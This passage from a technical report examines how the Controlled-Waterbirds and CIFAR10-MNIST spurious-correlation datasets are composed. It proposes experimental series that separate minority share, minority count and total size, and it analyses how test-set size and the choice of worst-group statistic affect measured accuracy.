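| Class ratio 3 | 1,400 | 200 | 600 (assumed) | 4,200 (assumed) | 6,400 |
| Mixed | 1,800 | 600 | 200 | 3,600 | 6,200 |

The table makes landbirds the larger class in the series that varies the class ratio, although Li and colleagues write the ratio with waterbirds first and landbirds second, which suggests the opposite. If the ratio meant waterbirds divided by landbirds, a ratio of 3 would require 3 × 1,600 = 4,800 waterbirds, but the benchmark has only about 2,660. Even a ratio of 2 would require 3,200, and new backgrounds wouldn't make up the shortfall.

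The larger class must therefore be landbirds, unless Li and colleagues repeated images without saying so. The notation probably has the two classes in the wrong order. The mixed setting also has more landbirds (3,800) than waterbirds (2,400).

The paper doesn't specify how the landbirds are divided between the two backgrounds at class ratios 2 and 3. The table assumes the same proportions as in the waterbird class, with one minority image for every seven majority images. The dataset could instead keep 200 landbirds over water and put the other 3,000 or 4,600 over land. The benchmark has enough images for either split, so the number available doesn't show which one was used. The second split would lower the group imbalance ratio among landbirds from 0.14 to 0.07 at class ratio 2 and to 0.04 at class ratio 3.

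### CIFAR10-MNIST and where its images come from

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 6,000 per class. Li and colleagues take the cars and trucks and join each photograph to an MNIST image of a zero or a one. The type of vehicle is the class, and the digit is the spurious attribute.

Joined images of this kind go back to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). They wanted to know whether a network would use a complicated feature when a simpler one also predicted the label. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32, so they added a black border to each digit and copied the result into all three colour channels. They then stacked the digit and the photograph vertically to make an image 64 pixels high and 32 wide. They always paired zeros with cars and ones with trucks.

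To find out which half the network used, Shah and colleagues replaced the digits with randomly chosen ones and measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes. The separation fell to chance level, but it remained perfect when they randomized the vehicles instead. The network had learned only the digits, although the vehicles predicted the label equally well.

Li and colleagues call CIFAR10-MNIST their own construction and don't cite Shah and colleagues, but they use the same two vehicles and two digits. They also add mismatched images, which create minority groups. Shah and colleagues had no mismatched images, so neither feature in their training data was spurious, and ignoring the vehicles didn't reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary test images. In CIFAR10-MNIST, a classifier that uses only the digit fails on every minority image.

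Later versions extend the design to all ten classes. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) credits Shah and colleagues and pairs each digit with one CIFAR-10 class. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses the same kind of pairing in training but combines digits and photographs at random in the test set.

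In one training set from *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the digit 1 appears with both cars and cats and the digit 2 with both dogs and trucks, so the digit only narrows the answer to two classes. The network still prioritized the digit. The digit in CIFAR10-MNIST is therefore a spurious attribute that networks readily use, even when it doesn't determine the label.

### The six CIFAR10-MNIST settings

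One series keeps the classes equal and varies the size of the minority groups. The other keeps 4,800 cars and reduces the number of trucks to give car-to-truck ratios of 4/3, 4/2 and 4/1.

| Setting | Cars, majority digit | Cars, minority digit | Trucks, minority digit | Trucks, majority digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority groups of 400 | 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 4,000 | 8,800 |
| Minority groups of 600 | 4,000 | 600 | 600 | 4,000 | 9,200 |
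| Minority groups of 800 | 4,000 | 800 | 800 | 4,000 | 9,600 |
| Class ratio 4/3 | 4,000 | 800 | 600 (assumed) | 3,000 (assumed) | 8,400 |
| Class ratio 4/2 | 4,000 | 800 | 400 (assumed) | 2,000 (assumed) | 7,200 |
| Class ratio 4/1 | 4,000 | 800 | 200 (assumed) | 1,000 (assumed) | 6,000 |

Li and colleagues again give the total size of the smaller class but not its division into groups. The table assumes that the trucks are split in the same proportions as the cars, and there is better evidence for this than in Controlled-Waterbirds. The assumption gives majority groups of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 trucks against 4,000 cars, which would explain why the paper writes the ratios as 4/3, 4/2 and 4/1 instead of simplifying them. If the minority group stayed at 800 trucks instead, the majority group would have only 400 at the highest ratio, half as many as the minority group.

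The number of training runs also fits one dataset per setting. Li and colleagues report 36 runs for each CIFAR10-MNIST series, or three datasets times the 12 combinations of training settings they tested. Their 12, 18 and 6 runs for Controlled-Waterbirds fit four, three and one datasets in the same way. These counts confirm that there are 14 settings, but not how the larger or smaller class divides.

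In CIFAR10-MNIST, a builder can join any car to either digit, so the source photographs limit only the total number of cars, not the number in each group as in Controlled-Waterbirds. The largest class has 4,800 images, which is within the 5,000 photographs per class in CIFAR-10's training set. Two groups of 4,000 cars would require 8,000 photographs, more than the 6,000 per class in all of CIFAR-10, so a balanced version needs smaller majority groups or repeated photographs.

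The dataset by Shah and colleagues may already contain repeated photographs. They report 50,000 training images for their two classes, but CIFAR-10's training set has only 10,000 cars and trucks. Either they used each photograph about five times with different digits, or the figure describes the whole of CIFAR-10. If they reused photographs, the dataset gives a network much less variety to learn from than 50,000 different photographs would.

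### What to record so that others can rebuild a dataset

The most reliable record is a file with one row per image, listing the source image, its class, its spurious attribute and its training, validation or test split. A random seed is less reliable because it reproduces the same selection only with the same code and order of source files. Li and colleagues have released their code, which is the first place to look for choices the paper doesn't explain.

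The file lets readers count every group directly instead of interpreting a ratio. It also shows whether the builder used exact group sizes or assigned the attribute at random. Random assignment with a probability of 0.1 gives an average of 200 minority images in a class of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 13. That variation is harmless if the builder reports the actual count, but it adds noise to a series meant to change group sizes by fixed amounts.

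Some choices don't appear in the counts and need a written description:

- For Colored-MNIST, the exact colours, which class each one follows, the amount of label noise, and whether the labels were flipped before or after colouring.
- For Controlled-Waterbirds, which of the benchmark's original splits supplied the images, whether any birds received new backgrounds, and what the builder did with images known to have incorrect labels.
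- For CIFAR10-MNIST, which digit goes with which vehicle, where the digit sits, how the images were padded or resized, and whether any photograph appears more than once.

The builder of a series of datasets should also record whether images carry over from one setting to the next. A minority group of 400 waterbirds over land could contain the 200 from the previous setting plus 200 new ones, or all 400 could be drawn again at random. If they are redrawn, some of the difference in results between two settings may come from which birds were sampled.

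## Choosing group sizes so that one quantity changes at a time

A dataset with two classes and two values of the spurious attribute has four groups, so an experimenter can freely choose only four quantities that describe its composition, and these determine the rest. Changing the balance between groups always changes the size of at least one group, so the experimenter has to decide which quantities to hold fixed. In the published Controlled-Waterbirds and CIFAR10-MNIST series, several quantities change at once.

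### From four choices to four counts

One convenient set of choices is the total number of images N, the share p of images that show waterbirds, the minority share s₁ among waterbirds, and the minority share s₂ among landbirds. They give the four counts directly:

| Group | Symbol | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | A | N · p · (1 − s₁) |
| Waterbirds over land | B | N · p · s₁ |
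| Landbirds over water | C | N · (1 − p) · s₂ |
| Landbirds over land | D | N · (1 − p) · (1 − s₂) |

An experimenter who starts from ratios can convert them to shares first. If waterbirds are the smaller class and the class imbalance ratio is k, then p = 1 / (1 + k). A group imbalance ratio r gives a minority share of r / (1 + r).

For example, suppose a dataset has 4,800 images, a class imbalance ratio of 2 and a group imbalance ratio of 1/7 in both classes. Then p is 1/3 and both minority shares are 1/8. The 1,600 waterbirds divide into 1,400 over water and 200 over land, and the 3,200 landbirds into 400 over water and 2,800 over land. When the formulas give fractions, the easiest fix is to adjust N until all four counts are whole numbers.

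### Quantities that follow from the counts

The number of minority images is B + C, or N · (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂). It grows with the size of the dataset even when every ratio stays the same.

The group sizes also determine the probability of the label given the attribute. The proportion of waterbirds among images with a water background is A / (A + C), and the proportion of landbirds among images with a land background is D / (B + D). These proportions can differ widely even when both classes have the same minority share. In the original Waterbirds training set, 5% of each class has the mismatched background. But landbirds make up 14.8% of the images with water, while waterbirds make up only 1.6% of the images with land, according to the table by Idrissi and colleagues with its swapped names corrected. A land background is much stronger evidence about the label than a water background because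 most of the birds are landbirds.

The phi coefficient summarizes the association between label and attribute in one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two variables that each have two values:

φ = (A·D − B·C) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)].

It is 0 when the background carries no information about the class and 1 when each class has its own background without exception. In terms of the four choices,

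φ = (1 − s₁ − s₂) · √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))],

where q = p(1 − s₁) + (1 − p)s₂ is the share of images with a water background. If the classes are equal in size and have the same minority share s, this reduces to φ = 1 − 2s. Changing the class sizes changes φ even if both minority shares stay fixed.

This correlation affects how much a model gains by using the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that some reliance can improve performance on test data with the same correlation. An experimenter who varies class size and finds that reliance changes therefore needs to know whether φ changed too.

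An experimenter could choose φ directly and calculate one of the minority shares from it. They would still choose four numbers, and those would determine everything else.

### What changed together in the published series

In one Controlled-Waterbirds series, Li and colleagues keep both majority groups at 1,800 images and raise both minority groups from 200 to 800. The counts below are for the whole dataset, and the training set has 70% of each group.

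| Size of each minority group | Total images | All minority images | Minority share | Group imbalance ratio | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 4,400 | 800 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 600 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 5,200 | 1,600 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

For the setting with 200 images in each minority group, φ is

(1,800 × 1,800 − 200 × 200) / (2,000 × 2,000) = 3,200,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.80.

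With 800 images it is

(1,800 × 1,800 − 800 × 800) / (2,600 × 2,600) = 2,600,000 / 6,760,000 = 0.38.

The series changes the group imbalance ratio as intended, but it also quadruples the number of minority images and adds 30% to the total. If worst-group accuracy rises along the series, the cause could be the weaker correlation or the additional pictures of waterbirds on land. The increase in the total is probably less of a problem, but it also lengthens training. Li and colleagues run the first stage of BAM for 100 passes through the data in every setting, so the largest dataset gets about 30% more updates than the smallest.

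Their class-ratio series has different side effects. It fixes the waterbirds at 1,400 over water and 200 over land, and adds landbirds. If the landbirds keep the same 1:7 split, the counts imply the following:

| Class imbalance ratio | Total images | Landbirds over water | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 200 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
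| 2 | 4,800 | 400 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 600 | 70.0% | 4.5% | 0.70 |

At a ratio of 1, φ is (1,400 × 1,400 − 200 × 200) / (1,600 × 1,600) = 0.75. At a ratio of 3, the classes have 1,600 and 4,800 images and the backgrounds have 2,000 and 4,400, so

φ = (1,400 × 4,200 − 200 × 600) / √(1,600 × 4,800 × 2,000 × 4,400) = 5,760,000 / 8,220,949 ≈ 0.70.

The total doubles, and the correlation becomes slightly weaker. A rule based only on the background is right on 87.5% of the images at every ratio, but the accuracy of always guessing "landbird" rises from 50% to 75%, so the background adds less accuracy beyond that guess.

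Although φ changes only slightly, waterbirds over land fall from 12.5% to 4.5% of the images with a land background. Their number stays at 200 and their share of the waterbirds stays at one in eight. A land background is therefore much stronger evidence for "landbird" at the end of the series than at the start. If accuracy on this group falls, the cause may be the class imbalance ratio or the group's smaller share of the land images.

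Whether φ rises or falls depends on how the landbirds are split between the backgrounds, which the paper doesn't state. If the number of landbirds over water stays at 200 and all the added birds go over land, φ rises from 0.75 to 0.83 instead of falling to 0.70. A reader would need the actual counts to explain the results by the strength of the correlation.

The CIFAR10-MNIST series have similar problems. In the group-ratio series, raising the minority groups from 400 to 800 images each adds 9% to the total and lowers φ from 0.82 to 0.67. In the class-ratio series, the larger class stays fixed while the smaller one shrinks, so the total falls from 8,400 to 6,000. If the trucks keep the same split as the cars, φ falls from 0.66 to 0.58 and the number of trucks with the minority digit falls from 600 to 200. A higher class imbalance ratio therefore comes with more data in Controlled-Waterbirds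 but less in CIFAR10-MNIST, which alone could make the two sets of results differ.

These side effects matter less for Li and colleagues' purpose, which was to test whether their stopping rule, ClassDiff, works across varied compositions. That test only requires the compositions to differ. Using the same series to measure the effect of an imbalance ratio would also require other quantities to stay fixed as the ratio changes.

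### Why a ratio and a count may act differently

There are theoretical reasons to expect the minority share and the number of minority images to have different effects, so it may matter that they change together. The evidence does not yet show which has the larger effect for images like these.

Sagawa and colleagues studied the question with synthetic data. Each example has 100 core numbers, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the label (+1 or −1), and 100 spurious numbers, drawn from one centred on the attribute. The core numbers have a variance of 100 and the spurious numbers a variance of 1, so the attribute is much easier to infer from these numbers than the label. The training set has 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The researchers trained classifiers of increasing size, giving extra weight to the minority groups.

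The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a classifier too small to fit every training example. Very large classifiers had lower average error, but their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. Larger classifiers no longer did worse when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, or when the majority and minority groups were equal in size.

This supports the idea that group imbalance leads large models to use the spurious feature, but the simulation changes the majority share and the number of minority examples together. The total stays at 3,000, so lowering the majority share from 90% to 50% raises the number of minority examples from 300 to 1,500. A higher majority share also hurt the small classifiers, which seem to rely mainly on the core features. Memorization can't easily explain that result, but a shortage of minority examples could.

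Their explanation for the large models, that training favours the solution with the fewest images to memorize, depends mainly on the share. In their simplified linear model, with m minority examples among N, the squared size of the weights is at most k₁ + k₂m if the model uses the background and at least k₃N if it uses the bird, where the k's are positive constants. Training prefers smaller weights, so using the background is cheaper whenever

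k₁ + k₂m < k₃N, or m/N < k₃/k₂ − k₁/(k₂N).

As N grows, the last term disappears and only the minority share m/N matters. Doubling every group would not remove the advantage of using the background, but removing majority images would, because N falls while m stays the same. A model that uses the background must still memorize every minority image, while a model that uses the bird now has fewer hard-to-read majority birds to memorize.

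The result on CelebA fits this account. A large model trained on a group-balanced subset with 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the images with reweighting. But Sagawa and colleagues point out that their theory assumes models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. If a model instead relies on it because the core feature is more complex, counting memorized examples may not predict when the model switches.

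*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation for why removing majority images helps. It studies the maximum-margin classifier, the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The boundary's position depends only on the most extreme points in each class, and a large group tends to contain more extreme points than a small one. The majority groups therefore tilt the boundary toward the spurious feature, and removing majority images undoes this tilt.

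The size of this effect depends on how the features are distributed. For a bell curve, the largest of n values lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. By this approximation, the largest value in a majority group of 1,080 is about 0.64 standard deviations higher than the largest in a minority group of 120, and cutting the majority to 120 removes the difference. Increasing the groups from 30 and 270 to 160 and 1,440 keeps the 1:9 ratio and reduces the difference only from 0.74 to 0.63. The effect disappears in large groups if the features have a fixed maximum, as they do when spread evenly over an interval.

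Chaudhuri and colleagues tested balancing using features from a network trained on Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88%, or from 66% to 89% when they used only the four main dimensions of the features. The features did not look evenly spread, so extreme points may contribute to the gain, but an improvement would also be expected under the memorization account.

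Other work gives more weight to the number of minority examples. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, derive a limit that no training method can beat in the worst case. For m minority and M majority examples, the error above the best achievable is at least

1 / [200 · (m(2 − τ) + Mτ)^(1/3)].

Here τ measures how much the two distributions of inputs overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. If τ is 0, the formula does not depend on the number of majority examples, so adding more of them would not lower the limit. Quadrupling the number of minority examples would lower it by about 37%.

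The formula is useful for the trend in error but not for its size. With 400 minority images and no overlap, it guarantees an excess error of only about 0.05 percentage points. It also covers the worst case over a broad class of problems, where examples from one group may carry no information about the other. Waterbirds has more structure, because a gull looks much the same over water and over land. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks learned to recognize birds even without minority images, so majority images carry some useful information.

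Chatterji and colleagues also ran an experiment that started with 2,500 cat photographs and 500 dog photographs. Adding only dogs improved accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the number of examples in the rare class. The experiment varied class imbalance but had no spurious attribute, so it doesn't show whether a network would classify an image by the bird or by its background.

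Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, include both group size and total size in a formula for a group's error:

error ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · N^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, N is the total, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results (p and τ have different meanings here than above). The fit combined runs at a fixed total with runs that varied both sizes. When a network sorted images of animals and vehicles by whether they move by air or by land, the total had almost no influence. The exponent p was about 0.5 for both groups, so four times as many examples from a group would roughly halve the part of its error that more data can remove. On book reviews, the total also mattered.

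Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different constants in their formula can fit the same results. They also balanced the labels within each group of their image dataset, so a network could not use the group to predict the label. The formula has no term that could make additional majority images harmful, but under the memorization account, adding them will eventually make a large model rely on the background. Changing the majority count while holding the minority count fixed would test this disagreement.

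### Three series within the Waterbirds limits

In the plan below, the two classes are the same size and have the same minority share, so only the size of each minority group and the size of each majority group can vary. The three series vary these sizes in different ways, but all include a setting with 120 minority and 1,080 majority images in each class.

The counts are for training images only. The source has about 830 waterbirds over land and 1,830 over water. Training sets use at most 600 and 1,440 of them, respectively, which leaves at least 230 of each for validation and testing, so every setting can use the same held-out images. Since the source totals are estimates, a builder should count the images before fixing the plan.

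| Series | Each minority group | Each majority group | Total | Minority share | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 60 | 1,140 | 2,400 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Fixed total | 120 | 1,080 | 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fixed total | 240 | 960 | 2,400 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fixed total | 360 | 840 | 2,400 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Fixed total | 600 | 600 | 2,400 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fixed minority | 120 | 120 | 480 | 0.50 | 0 |
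| Fixed minority | 120 | 280 | 800 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Fixed minority | 120 | 480 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fixed minority | 120 | 1,080 | 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fixed ratios | 30 | 270 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fixed ratios | 60 | 540 | 1,200 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fixed ratios | 120 | 1,080 | 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fixed ratios | 160 | 1,440 | 3,200 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Because the shared setting appears three times, the plan needs 11 datasets. The following table shows how worst-group accuracy would change if it depended on only one quantity and increased with that quantity.

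| Accuracy depends only on | Fixed total, minority share rising | Fixed minority, majority growing | Fixed ratios, total growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minority images | Rises | Stays level | Rises |
| Minority share | Rises | Falls | Stays level |
| Total number of images | Stays level | Rises | Rises |

The fixed-total series measures the effect of dividing a given number of images differently, which is the choice someone faces when they can collect only a limited number. Total size can't explain differences in the results, but the series can't separate the effect of the minority groups' share from the effect of their count. When the minority share rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the minority groups quadruple in size while the majority groups shrink by only 16%, so the comparison is close to one that only adds minority images.

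The fixed-minority series shows whether majority images help or harm when the number of minority images is held constant. If accuracy falls as the majority grows, the number of minority images can't be the reason. The total number of images and φ still change, and the benefit of more bird pictures may partly cancel the harm from a stronger correlation. If accuracy stays level, majority images may have no effect, or these two effects may offset each other.

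Group subsampling also provides a check on this series, because it trains on 120 images per group in every setting. If the minority images and the tuning procedure stay the same, its accuracy should differ between settings only by chance. Any differences then give an estimate of the noise from training and from the choice of majority images.

The fixed-ratio series holds both imbalance ratios, φ and the probability of the label given the background constant. It shows whether more data helps when the composition stays the same. The minority count, majority count and total all grow together, so this series can't show which of them is responsible. Combined with the fixed-minority series, it can separate the effect of minority images from that of majority images. Over a modest range, one could fit

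accuracy ≈ k + α · log₂(minority group size) + β · log₂(majority group size).

The fixed-minority series gives β, the change for each doubling of the majority groups. The fixed-ratio series gives α + β, because both groups double together. These two numbers predict the fixed-total results. For instance, raising the minority share from 0.10 to 0.20 doubles the minority groups and cuts the majority groups from 1,080 to 960, so the predicted change is α − 0.17β. A large prediction error would mean that the two effects don't add, perhaps because the model switches from relying on the background to relying on the bird at a particular share.

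The setting with 60 minority and 540 majority images in each class allows two more comparisons. One is with the fixed-total setting that also has 60 images in each minority group but has larger majority groups, so its minority share is 0.05 instead of 0.10. This repeats the fixed-minority comparison with smaller minority groups. The other is with the fixed-minority setting that also has 1,200 images in total but has a minority share of 0.20. This repeats the fixed-total comparison with half as many images.

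Dataset size also affects training length. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, the network gets five times as many updates on the 2,400-image dataset as on the 480-image one. If the number of updates is fixed, it makes five times as many passes through the smaller dataset and has more chance to memorize it. Both choices add a difference besides size, so the experimenter should report which one they used and ideally repeat the shared setting and the smallest dataset under both. The smallest groups have only 30 images, so results may depend on which birds they contain. Repeating the experiment with several random draws of the images would show how much.

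All three series keep the classes equal, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the class imbalance ratio. An experimenter could study it by holding the total at 2,400 and both minority shares at 0.10 while changing the class sizes. At a ratio of 3, the dataset would have 540 waterbirds over water, 60 waterbirds over land, 180 landbirds over water and 1,620 landbirds over land. The total no longer doubles as in the published series, but φ still falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and the number of waterbirds over land falls from 120 to 60. Comparing the result with the fixed-ratio setting that also has 60 waterbirds over land would help show how much of any drop in performance comes from the smaller group alone.

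## Splitting the data and measuring worst-group accuracy

Splitting the data further shrinks the rare groups, which matter most in these experiments. Li and colleagues divide each controlled dataset 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets. A minority group of 200 images then has 140 for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing, so each test image accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the group's accuracy.

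### How precisely a test set measures a group

If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set contains n images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n].

This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. At a true accuracy of 85%, it takes these values:

| Dataset | Test images in the smallest group | Standard error (points) |
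|---|---|---|
| Controlled-Waterbirds, minority groups of 200 | 30 | 6.5 |
| Controlled-Waterbirds, minority groups of 400 | 60 | 4.6 |
| Controlled-Waterbirds, minority groups of 800 | 120 | 3.3 |
| CelebA | 180 | 2.7 |
| Original Waterbirds | 642 | 1.4 |

When a minority group of 200 is compared with one of 800, the two errors combine to √(6.5² + 3.3²), or about 7.3 points. The measured difference can therefore be off by 14 points, which could hide a real improvement of 10 points.

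If the builder shuffles the whole dataset before splitting it, the number of test images will also vary around 30, with a standard deviation of about 5 in a dataset of 4,000. Splitting each group separately fixes the number at 30.

Published counts for the original Waterbirds test set disagree slightly. *ExMap* (2024) and *DRoP* (2024) both list 642 images in each waterbird group and 2,255 in each landbird group, which add up to the known total of 5,794. Hill and colleagues also give 642 for the waterbird groups but 2,225 for the landbird groups, which is probably a misprint because it would leave the total 60 short. The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues report, such as 1.1 points for group DRO at 91.4%, are also consistent with 642 images.

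### Why the lowest measured accuracy is biased downward

A second problem is that measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward. If both minority groups have a true accuracy of 85%, chance will still make one measured accuracy lower than the other, and worst-group accuracy is the lower one. If the two measurements are independent and have roughly normal errors with the same standard error (SE), the lower one falls below the true value by SE/√π on average, or about 0.56 standard errors.

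With 30 test images per minority group, the expected worst-group accuracy is about 81.3% instead of the true 85%. With 120 it is 83.2%, and with 642 it is 84.2%. Raising the minority groups from 200 to 800 images would therefore appear to improve worst-group accuracy by almost two points even if the classifier did not improve. The calculation assumes that the majority groups never have the lowest measured accuracy. The bias shrinks when one minority group is clearly harder than the other. With a true gap of 10 points and 30 test images per group, it is less than a point.

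More groups make the bias larger. For *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with up to 12 classes and 12 artistic styles, or 144 groups. They estimate that the lowest of K² group accuracies falls √(2 ln K²) standard deviations below the mean. This formula overestimates the drop when there are few groups. For four groups it gives 1.67 standard deviations, while the exact value for normal errors is 1.03.

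One proposal is to choose models by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, which is less noisy than the accuracy of the single worst group. With 64 groups, this led to better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group on five of six datasets. It could also help with the ten-colour version of Colored-MNIST, which has 100 groups. With only four groups, the average of the worst three is close to ordinary accuracy, so a model that does badly on the worst group could still be chosen.

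Bootstrapping, which recomputes a result on many random resamples of the test images, does not remove the bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) makes this point about summaries of group differences in general, explaining that resampling adds noise to group accuracies that are already noisy. An experimenter can instead use the validation set to identify the worst group and then report that group's accuracy on the test set. This avoids picking the lowest number from the test results, but the reported accuracy will be somewhat too high if the validation set identifies the wrong group.

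### When the validation and test sets change with the training set

A proportional split gives the validation and test sets the same mix of groups as the training set, so changing the training ratio also changes the measurement. The example below follows two hypothetical checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved at different points in training. It assumes classes of equal size and the same accuracies in both.

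| Checkpoint | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average at minority share 0.10 | Average at minority share 0.31 | Average with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 86.3% | 79.0% |
| B | 93% | 85% | 92.2% | 90.5% | 89.0% |

The two shares are those of the Controlled-Waterbirds settings with minority groups of 200 and 800. Checkpoint A's average accuracy is almost eight points lower in the second setting, even though the checkpoint is the same. Selecting by average validation accuracy would mean choosing A in the first setting and B in the second, which would raise worst-group accuracy from 60% to 85%. That increase would look like an effect of the training data but would come from the selection rule.

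Selecting by worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, but it requires group labels, and its noise still depends on the size of the validation groups. Selecting by ClassDiff, which compares accuracy between classes, still has the problem because a class's accuracy is an average over its groups.

In the original Waterbirds dataset, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set. In the validation and test sets, they placed half of each class on water and half on land. If they had kept the 95% correlation in the test set, it would have had about 64 waterbirds over land instead of 642, and the standard error for an accuracy of 85% on that group would have been 4.5 points instead of 1.4. They also wanted to tune the methods they were comparing in a stable way, and warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be noisier.

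The test set is balanced only within each class. It has 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, although *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as balanced. Average accuracy on it also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, as does *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), while *DRoP* also reports the plain fraction of correct test images. The 97.3% average that Liu and colleagues report for ERM would fall to about 85.9% if calculated as a plain fraction.

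### Reserving a balanced test set first

The solution is to choose the test images before choosing any training set:

1. Count the images available in every group.
2. Decide how large a standard error is acceptable, and calculate the number of test images per group as n = p(1 − p) / SE². At 85% accuracy, a standard error of 3 points requires 142 images and one of 2 points requires 319.
3. Draw that number at random from every group and set the images aside as the test set for all settings.
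4. Draw a smaller validation set in the same way.
5. Draw every training set from the images that remain.

The number required depends on the accuracy expected. At 50%, where the standard error is largest, 3 points requires 278 images.

Waterbirds over land are the scarcest group. The original dataset has 56 in training, 133 in validation and 642 in testing, for a total of 831, which matches the total listed by Mussard and colleagues. Every image used for testing is unavailable for training:

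| Test images per group | Standard error at 85% (points) | Validation images per group | Waterbirds over land left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 681 |
| 150 | 2.9 | 75 | 606 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 100 | 531 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 150 | 381 |
| 400 | 1.8 | 200 | 231 |
| 642 (original split) | 1.4 | 133 | 56 |

A fixed-total series whose largest minority groups have 600 training images leaves 150 test images per group. If the experimenter drops this balanced setting and stops at 360, each group can have about 320 test images and 150 validation images, and the standard error falls to 2 points. However, the balanced setting is the only one in which the background carries no information about the class.

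The validation set can probably be smaller than the test set. Li and colleagues tuned BAM on the original Waterbirds with smaller and smaller parts of its labelled validation set. Worst-group test accuracy was 89.8% with all of it, 89.1% with 20%, 88.4% with 10% and 86.2% with 5%. A 20% sample has about 27 images from each waterbird group, so a validation group of 30 may be enough to choose settings for BAM. They also found that BAM is not very sensitive to its settings, so other methods might need more images.

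Compositing new images relaxes the trade-off. Sagawa and colleagues released scripts for changing the backgrounds and group sizes in Waterbirds. A builder could use them to reserve 400 of the 2,663 waterbirds and paste each one onto both water and land, which gives 400 test images in each waterbird group and leaves 2,263 waterbirds for training and validation. Testing on these paired images also shows whether the classifier's prediction changes when only the background does. The same approach works for CIFAR10-MNIST. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 cars and 1,000 trucks, and joining each photograph to both a zero and a one gives 1,000 test images per group, with a standard error of 1.1 points for each group's accuracy.

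All versions of a bird or vehicle must stay in the same split. Otherwise, a network could recognize a test bird it saw in training. Mussard and colleagues apply this rule to the stylized versions of each photograph.

A balanced validation set is less realistic, because people usually split off part of their training data for validation, so it has the same imbalance. An experimenter who wants to study model selection under those conditions should use a validation set that matches the training mix, but can still keep the test set fixed and balanced.

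### Seeds and repeated draws

Training the same network twice gives different results because of random choices such as the order of the images. Repeating the training with several random seeds measures this variation, but not the error from having a limited number of test images. Li and colleagues report 89.2% for BAM on the original Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points over three seeds. The standard error from the 642 test images is about 1.2 points. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

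A third source of variation is which images end up in the training set, which matters most for small groups. With D random draws of the training set and S seeds for each draw, the variance of the average result on a fixed test set is approximately

σ²(draw) / D + σ²(seed) / (D · S) + p(1 − p) / n.

Running more seeds per draw reduces only the middle term, the uncertainty from seeds. If the standard deviation is 3 points between draws and 2 points between seeds, three draws with five seeds each leave an uncertainty of 1.8 points from the first two terms, while fifteen draws with one seed each leave 0.9 points. A few of the draws still need several seeds so that the experimenter can separate variation between seeds from variation between draws.

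Mussard and colleagues used 10 subsamples with five seeds each when they compared rules for choosing models. Judging by the run counts, Li and colleagues ran each combination of dataset and training settings only once in their controlled experiments.

### Tuning budget and training length

Every dataset in a series should get the same number of tuning attempts over the same range. Li and colleagues tried three values of BAM's upweight factor (the number of times each misclassified image appears in the second stage) when they varied the minority groups in Controlled-Waterbirds, but six when they varied the class ratio. The best of six noisy validation scores tends to be higher than the best of three, even if the settings are equally good.

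The three values were 70, 100 and 120, while the six started at 10. Larger minority groups may need less upweighting, so all three values could be too high for the most balanced datasets in the series.

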